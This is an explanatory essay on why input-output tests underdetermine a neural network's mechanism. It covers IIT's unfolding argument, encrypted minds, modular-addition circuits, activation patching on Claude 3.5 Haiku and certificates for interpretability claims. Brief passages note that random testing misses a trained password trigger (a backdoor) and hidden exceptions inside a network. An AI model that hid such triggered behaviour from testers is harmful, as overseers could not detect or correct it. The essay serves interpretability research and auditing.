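For the recurrent network, the least damaging cut isolates the least reliable unit, which is correct 78% of the time. Without its inputs, that unit is correct only half the time, a loss of log₂(0.78/0.5), or about 0.64 bits. The formula multiplies this loss by the probability that all four units work correctly, about 0.44, which gives φ ≈ 0.28 bits. In the chain, nothing feeds into the first unit, so cutting it off from incoming signals changes nothing and φ = 0.

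The match depends on the two-step delay. If the experimenter reads the output after one step, from unit 2 of the chain, the probability of a given output can differ between the networks by as much as 0.477. But He and colleagues also prove that every network of this kind has a feed-forward twin with φ = 0 for any chosen delay. For a network of n units and a delay of T steps, the twin needs n(T + 1) units, so the four-unit network's twin for a two-step delay needs 12.

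### What a look inside can settle

No number of input-output trials at the chosen delay can distinguish the two networks, but recording a single interior unit can. If the recurrent network is the real one and the sensor is slightly unreliable, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of that network. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. He and colleagues conclude that the unfolding argument shows only that we cannot tell mechanisms apart by behaviour alone.

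*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives a similar reply. It compares a recurrent system with an unrolled copy and a table of outputs, and argues that unfolding shows only that the three have the same inputs and outputs. On this view, the unfolding argument succeeds against theories that identify consciousness with an input-output function, and against causal structure theories that consider only what a system actually does. It fails against a theory based on how the system would respond if someone intervened on its parts, because the three would respond differently.

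These replies show that researchers can study the mechanism experimentally, but not that the mechanism produces consciousness. Suppose a laboratory measures φ in both networks and gets 0.28 and 0. To find out whether only the first has experiences, it would need some further sign of experience, usually a report. Larger pairs of networks with matching input-output behaviour would give identical reports. Supporters of IIT can gather evidence from human brains, where they assume that reports are broadly reliable, and then apply the theory to machines. This is ordinary scientific extrapolation, but the unfolding argument shows that researchers cannot test it by observing the machines' behaviour. Other published challenges dispute the argument's premises on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds, and the debate continues.

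### Hoel's argument about language models

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) uses such substitutions to argue that language models are not conscious. He requires a scientific theory of consciousness to be falsifiable, meaning that observations could count against it, and non-trivial, meaning roughly that it does more than label certain behaviour as conscious. He argues that many current theories fail these requirements, including some based on function and those based on causal structure.

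Current language models do not change their parameters while people use them. Each model maps the text so far to probabilities for what comes next, so other systems can have the same input-output function. Hoel argues that some of these equivalent systems could not count as conscious under any falsifiable and non-trivial theory, and that language models are too close to them to count as conscious under such a theory either. He claims that theories requiring continual learning are both falsifiable and non-trivial for humans. If learning from each experience is connected with consciousness in people, its absence would explain why language models lack consciousness.

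One objection is that continual learning does not prevent substitution over a limited time. A learner's next output depends on everything that has happened to it, but Block's table also chooses each reply by looking up the entire conversation so far. A table for one hour of Aunt Bertha's life would include whatever she learned during that hour. Hoel therefore needs a reason to give less weight to a learner's twins than to a language model's. A closeness requirement might provide one, since a fixed network is already a single function from text to probabilities, whereas a learner's table must cover whole histories. But the unrolled twin of a learner isn't especially remote, because it can repeat the learner's own steps in a longer network.

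A further difficulty is that even if no testable theory could imply that language models are conscious, it would not follow that they aren't, unless every fact about consciousness must be implied by some testable theory. Hoel's argument is therefore stronger as a reason not to assert that language models are conscious than as a proof that they are not.

### Minds under encryption

Looking inside a program helps only if someone can interpret what they find. In 2025, the researcher Jessica Taylor discussed minds run under encryption, which an observer might be unable to interpret even with full access to the machine.

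A machine can calculate with numbers it never receives. In a toy example, the owner of the number 12 adds a secret key, 30, and gives the machine 42. The machine adds 5 and returns 47. The owner subtracts 30 and gets 17, the right answer. Homomorphic encryption extends this idea to complicated calculations, though it takes much more computing time. In principle, a machine could run a detailed simulation of a person while handling only encrypted numbers.

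The machine's input-output function now depends on where someone draws the interface. It looks like noise if the interface takes in scrambled inputs and gives out scrambled outputs, but it is a conversation if the interface runs from the owner's questions to the decrypted replies. If consciousness depends on the algorithm, the simulated person may be conscious, because the machine still carries out the steps of their thinking in encrypted form. If the owner then destroys the key, nobody will be able to read the replies, but the computer continues as before. Anyone who thinks the mind vanishes at that point must explain how deleting a number on another continent could end it. If the mind remains, then a machine can contain a mind that nobody has a practical way of finding.

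MacAskill's worry about calculators applies to the toy example, where the scrambled numbers fit almost any interpretation. For instance, 42 could be 12 with a key of 30 or 40 with a key of 2. In the usual public-key systems, however, the published key and the scrambled data together determine the hidden data. So there can be a definite answer about which computation the machine is performing, even though finding it without the secret key may take longer than anyone has.

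IIT avoids this problem because it assesses the computer's physical connections, not the calculation they encode, so its result would be the same with or without the key. Yudkowsky's nonperson predicate does have the problem, because it depends on inspecting the program. It must return 1 for any encrypted program large enough to contain a person, even one that only calculates taxes.

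## Judging what tests of a neural network's behaviour show about how it works

An ordinary neural network's mechanism is hard to read even though nobody has encrypted it. A network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and each connection between units multiplies a number by a weight. Training adjusts the weights, of which there may be billions, until the outputs are good enough, so no programmer writes down the method. People usually have a record of tests, which may not be enough to establish how the network works. The tests may not determine the network's input-output function, and even if they do, the function may not determine the mechanism.

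### Two gaps

Suppose a network takes ten binary digits and answers yes or no. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. If someone tests 1,000 of them, 24 answers remain unknown, so 2²⁴ functions, about 16.8 million, match every test result. For any untested input, half of these functions return yes and half return no.

If a network passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the inputs it will meet, that is good evidence that it rarely errs on those inputs. A network that errs on more than 0.3% of them has a chance below 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, of passing every test. The tests give little evidence about one particular rare input, such as a password that someone trained the network to respond to, and no evidence about inputs from a different source.

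Testing a network on every input shows what function it computes, but not how it computes it. For example, a network with one input x, one hidden unit between input and output, and two weights can compute 6x in more than one way. The hidden unit holds 3x if the weights are 3 and then 2, but x if they are 1 and then 6.

| | Weights 3, then 2 | Weights 1, then 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 5 | 30 | 30 |
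| Error in the output if the input is 0.1 too high | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Error in the output if the hidden unit is 0.1 too high | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Output if someone sets the hidden unit to 5 | 10 | 30 |

Both networks multiply noise at the input by 6, so robustness to noisy inputs is extensional. Dantsin and Wolpert said the same of recurrent networks. Robustness to internal noise is intensional, because one network multiplies noise at the hidden unit by 2 and the other by 6.

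### How much the inside can vary

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom this leaves in larger networks with two layers of weights and no other operations. Let the matrix W₁ hold the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, so that the output for input x is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁.

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ therefore changes the hidden units' values but never the output. In the one-unit example, setting Q to 3 turns the weights 1 and 6 into 3 and 2.

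The activity in a network's hidden layer can form almost any pattern. Braun and colleagues took a network that had to place items in a hierarchy and chose weights that made the items' hidden activities, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The network still solved the task as well as possible.

They also showed which kinds of robustness narrow the choice. The extra error from noisy inputs depends only on the product W₂W₁, so it gives no information about how the network divides the work between its layers. The error from noisy weights does depend on that division. In the one-unit network with x = 1, if each weight has an independent random error with variance σ², the expected squared error of the output is

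(w₁² + w₂²)σ² + σ⁴.

The sum of squares is 13 for the weights 3 and 2, and 37 for 1 and 6. The smallest possible sum for two weights whose product is 6 is 12, when both are √6. Braun and colleagues proved that in larger networks, among the solutions that fit the training data as well as possible, those most robust to weight noise all have the same pattern of similarities between items in the hidden layer, and that the data determine this pattern. Solutions that perform well on a second set of data need not share a pattern.

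Networks for practical tasks also apply nonlinear operations, for which no complete analysis exists. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered them without changing their answers on the training images. Rescaling units, duplicating them or adding useless ones made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, although duplication did less damage because the copies averaged out some of the noise. Another alteration, which changed only the network's response to patterns that never occur in the training images, made it sensitive to noise in the images instead. In this case the altered and original networks compute different functions, but tests on the training images don't reveal the difference because it appears only when something such as noise takes an image outside the range where the two networks agree.

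Different hidden activities are weak evidence of different mechanisms. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) points out that rescaling or reordering a network's units changes the activities without changing the function. Armenta tested standard similarity measures on networks altered in this way, and none of the eight that returned a value treated them as exactly equivalent. Armenta proposes instead comparing a matrix that describes how a network's output depends on the input near a given point. For a common class of networks and almost every input, two networks that compute the same function near that input have the same matrix. The matrix is therefore a sound way to compare functions, but it cannot show when two networks compute the same function by different means.

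### Adding numbers on a circle

In these demonstrations, researchers rewrote the weights on purpose. Ordinary training might also produce different mechanisms for the same function, and the best evidence on whether it does comes from tasks small enough for researchers to test every input.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. The two networks they studied most closely gave the right answer for all 3,481 (59 × 59) pairs of inputs. Both networks represented the numbers as points on circles, like the hours on a clock face, but the researchers concluded that the networks combined these points by different algorithms, which they named Clock and Pizza.

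Adding 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock face shows how the two algorithms differ. The Clock algorithm adds the numbers' angles, 300° and 90°, to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the 10 and the 3, which lies on a line through the centre at 15°. The midpoint of any other pair that adds to 1 on the clock, such as 6 and 7, lies on the same line, so the line identifies the answer.

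The Pizza algorithm has difficulty with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the face, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The Pizza network compensated by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the Clock network.

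Each network gives a score to every candidate answer c and picks the highest. For inputs a and b on a circle with spacing w, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both formulas favour the right answer, but the Pizza score also shrinks as a and b move apart. On the 12-hour face, the extra factor is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. So the two networks compute the same function only if the output is just the chosen answer. If the output includes the scores, someone could distinguish the networks without looking inside. Zhong and colleagues also measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the internal representations of a and b. The similarity was 99.37% in the Pizza network and 33.36% in the Clock network.

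Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues analysed Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks, studying whole groups of units instead of one unit at a time. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in what reached a group of units. Plotted in those dimensions, the 3,481 pairs formed the flat disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the networks share an algorithm and that the Clock algorithm is possible but does not arise naturally.

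The shared disc shows that the networks are alike at one stage of the calculation, but their scores still differ. The dispute is partly about which stages must match before two networks count as running the same algorithm. Modular addition is now weaker evidence than it seemed in 2023 that training finds quite distinct methods. It is still a clear case in which perfect answers on every input did not reveal the method, since both sides had to look beyond the answers to argue about it.

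### One picture from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between two networks whose pictures of a skull look the same. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input in the grid. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. The researchers trained the other, which had the same architecture, from random weights to copy the skull.

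Every hidden unit also has a value at each pixel, so the researchers could draw each unit's values as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists. In the trained copy, the two sides become symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers that Kumar and colleagues call disorganised patchwork.

In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight altered how far the mouth opened, and changing another made the skull wink. In the copy, changing single weights produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed each network at its best and published all the others. They found the same contrast when they varied many weights at once in random directions.

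Kumar and colleagues give detailed evidence about three pictures and present the extension to large language models as a hypothesis. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a model from 2020, was given two sums three times each. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers every time, but always gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that the model used different mechanisms for different objects. Ordinary tests could find this fault because the outputs differed. If a newer model got both sums right, its answers would not show whether it used one mechanism or several.

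### Asking the network how it works

A language model can answer questions about its own method, but its description is another output that needs checking. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to the summary *Language model mysteries revealed*, they found that the model does mental arithmetic along parallel paths. But when a user asks how it added two numbers, it describes the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying.

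Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, examined a model that adds 6 and 8 by working out the sum on several circles in parallel. Each circle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by the circle's size, which is 0 for a circle of 2, 4 for a circle of 5 and 4 for a circle of 10. Together with the results from other circles, these remainders identify 14. The schoolbook method also gives 14, so you can't tell which method a model uses by checking its sums.

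Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from text in which people explain addition by carrying, and nothing in that text describes the model's own circuits. A model may therefore explain a valid way to do a sum when it used a different one, and this mismatch need not involve any attempt to mislead.

### Changing what happens inside

Researchers test claims about how a network works by changing its internal states. The simplest way is to set a state to a chosen value. In the earlier table, setting the hidden unit to 5 produces 10 in one network and 30 in the other, although both networks give the same output for every x. In a language model, researchers usually copy a state from one run into another, which is called activation patching.

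1. Run the model on a prompt and record its internal activities.
2. Run it on a similar prompt from which the relevant information is missing or different.
3. Repeat one of the runs, but replace the activity of a chosen component with its activity from the other run, and let the rest of the calculation continue.

If restoring a component's original activity brings back the original answer, the component was sufficient to restore that answer in this setting. If replacing the original activity makes the answer disappear, the component was necessary.

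Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might go through an intermediate step, "Texas", or it might have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the internal activity that represents Texas and activated the activity that represents California, which they had identified from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link alone would not have produced that answer, so the experiment is good evidence for the intermediate step, though the researchers found that a shortcut also operates alongside it.

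The researchers built a more readable replacement for parts of the model to find such steps, then checked its predictions on the model itself. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it covers only a small part of the mechanism. The Dallas result is strong evidence about one prompt, but it doesn't show how the model answers geography questions in general.

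Interventions can also reveal differences between networks with perfect scores. He and colleagues, whose recurrent network and feed-forward chain had the same outputs but different φ, also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether they had read an odd number of 1s. All 30 were right every time. The researchers gave a network three digits, replaced the activities of some hidden units with those from a run on three other digits, and then gave it three more. The replacement counted as a success if the final answer was correct for the other run's three digits followed by the last three.

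The smallest group for which this worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These sizes come from all 512 combinations of digits, so they are not sampling errors. But they show only how widely a network spreads the information. A network that stores the running result in three units may otherwise follow the same steps as one that stores it in two.

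### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass the same intervention test. Suppose two hidden units each compute the right answer, and the network returns yes if either unit does. Switching off only one unit doesn't change the output, so neither is necessary. Each is sufficient on its own, so "unit 1 produces the network's answer" and "unit 2 produces the network's answer" both pass a test of sufficiency.

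In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for cases where several explanations fit the same network. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer from binary inputs, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Many explanations passed the usual tests. Several circuits (subsets of the units and connections) could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could match the network's responses to interventions, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

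This is a problem for anyone who finds one circuit and calls it *the* mechanism, but less so for someone who wants to rule a mechanism out. For example, the Dallas experiment counts against pure memorisation even if several more detailed accounts of the intermediate step fit equally well.

Non-uniqueness can also make one mechanism look like many. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy from an earlier sequence, so that after A B C D, some other text and then A B C, the model should produce D. The researchers varied only how common the words or word fragments were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each model in each condition, which gave 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions ×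 3 runs).

The models seemed to use largely the same mechanism for rare and common fragments, even though the circuits found for them had different connections. Connections that the search found in only one frequency band generally improved performance in the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core that most bands shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal states from one band also worked in another.

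This can happen because the search method removes connections whose removal has little effect. In the network with two redundant units, the search could remove either unit, and the other would then look indispensable. Small differences in the inputs can decide which one stays. Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches in the same band also produced different circuits.

The method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. To check this, the researchers trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, they first switched off components to confirm that the two rules relied on different parts, and the method then detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the method could have missed a specialised advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also did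 not examine specialisation within a component.

The way researchers test a circuit also affects how accurate it appears. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, including connections the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid choosing a single explanation by asking whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. To check their method, they wrote by hand six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate.

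Their method compares the variants' internal representations and returns a score between 0 and 1. The score was high for variants of one algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting. These results are encouraging because the researchers knew which algorithm each variant used, but nobody knows this for trained models. The score also relies on similarities between representations, which Braun and colleagues showed can change while the function stays the same. Averaging over many variants reduces the risk that such changes distort the score, but the variants may not cover every way to implement an algorithm.

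### What finite experiments can certify

Interventions take time, and even researchers who can read every weight cannot try every prompt. He and colleagues calculated how many experiments are needed to support a claim about mechanism. They define a certificate as a rule for deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it under this rule is at most α.

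The number depends on how easily the permitted experiments can distinguish the actual mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. He and colleagues measure this as D\*, the average information per trial under the best choice of experiments. If D\* is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. If D\* is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

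log(1/α) / D\*

trials. With natural logarithms and α = 0.05, the top of the fraction is about 3.

For the two networks that compute 6x, tests of input and output give D\* = 0 for the claim "the hidden unit holds 3x". One exact recording of the hidden unit for a nonzero x shows whether the claim is true. Recording alone is not always enough. In one of He and colleagues' networks, two unrecorded units passed on a signal, and the recordings depended only on the product of their fidelities, which was 0.32. The recordings therefore could not distinguish fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 from fidelities of 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one of the hidden units directly did distinguish them.

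A claim that is only just true takes many trials to certify. For example, researchers might claim that replacing the states of certain components changes a model's answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, D\* is about 0.0167 and the minimum is about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, D\* falls to about 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200 trials. Reducing the gap between the true rate and 90% to a fifth of its size therefore makes the minimum roughly 29 times as large.

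How much testing a claim requires also depends on its wording. One successful example is enough to show that some group of at most two components is sufficient, but showing that no single component is sufficient requires evidence against every component. He et al. applied such claims to attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Ruling out each head individually took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

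Researchers audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on tasks such as naming a country's capital. Before each audit, they recorded the claim and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to test it. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small group of attention heads was sufficient for a task. Each took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range. Three models in one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads to pass the 90% threshold, while the smaller and larger models needed exactly three.

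Estimating a success rate from a batch of prompts, as is usually done, is less reliable. When He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts supported the claims 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts supported them 16% of the time.

A certificate covers only the claim as stated, for prompts drawn in the same way. Certifying that two heads are sufficient does not show what they compute or that no other pair is sufficient, so it doesn't solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. It does give a dependable answer to the narrower question of whether those two heads are sufficient. The largest models in use are much larger than the models in these audits.

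### When the function is enough

Someone who will use a fixed network on inputs like those in its tests usually needs to know only its input-output function, or even just its error rate. If a network sorts letters by postcode and has passed 1,000 random tests, it makes little difference to the post office which algorithm the network uses internally. Noise in the scanned images doesn't change this, since the network's response to a noisy image is part of its function.

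A network's function also includes its behaviour on new inputs, which the tests may not have determined. The mechanism is then evidence of what that behaviour will be. If interventions show that the network taking ten binary digits answers yes whenever the number of 1s is odd, an engineer can predict the 24 untested answers. This assumes that the same mechanism operates on those 24 inputs, and a hidden exception could make the prediction wrong. Looking for such exceptions inside the network may still be more practical than waiting for an input that triggers one. One example is searching a predictor for agents that might shape its forecasts.

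The mechanism matters to someone who plans to change the network, even if they know its whole function. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory. This is a form of weight noise, and it may affect two networks with the same function differently. Kumar and colleagues also expect a network's internal arrangement to affect further learning. They didn't test this in large models, but even the one-unit networks respond differently to training.

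Suppose a trainer wants both networks to compute 7x instead of 6x and gives them the example x = 1. The usual method changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the other weight. With a step size of 0.01, the weights 3 and 2 become 3.02 and 2.03, while 1 and 6 become 1.06 and 6.01. The first network now computes about 6.13x and the second about 6.37x. A test of their outputs can therefore distinguish them after one training step, even though they started with the same function and were trained on the same example.
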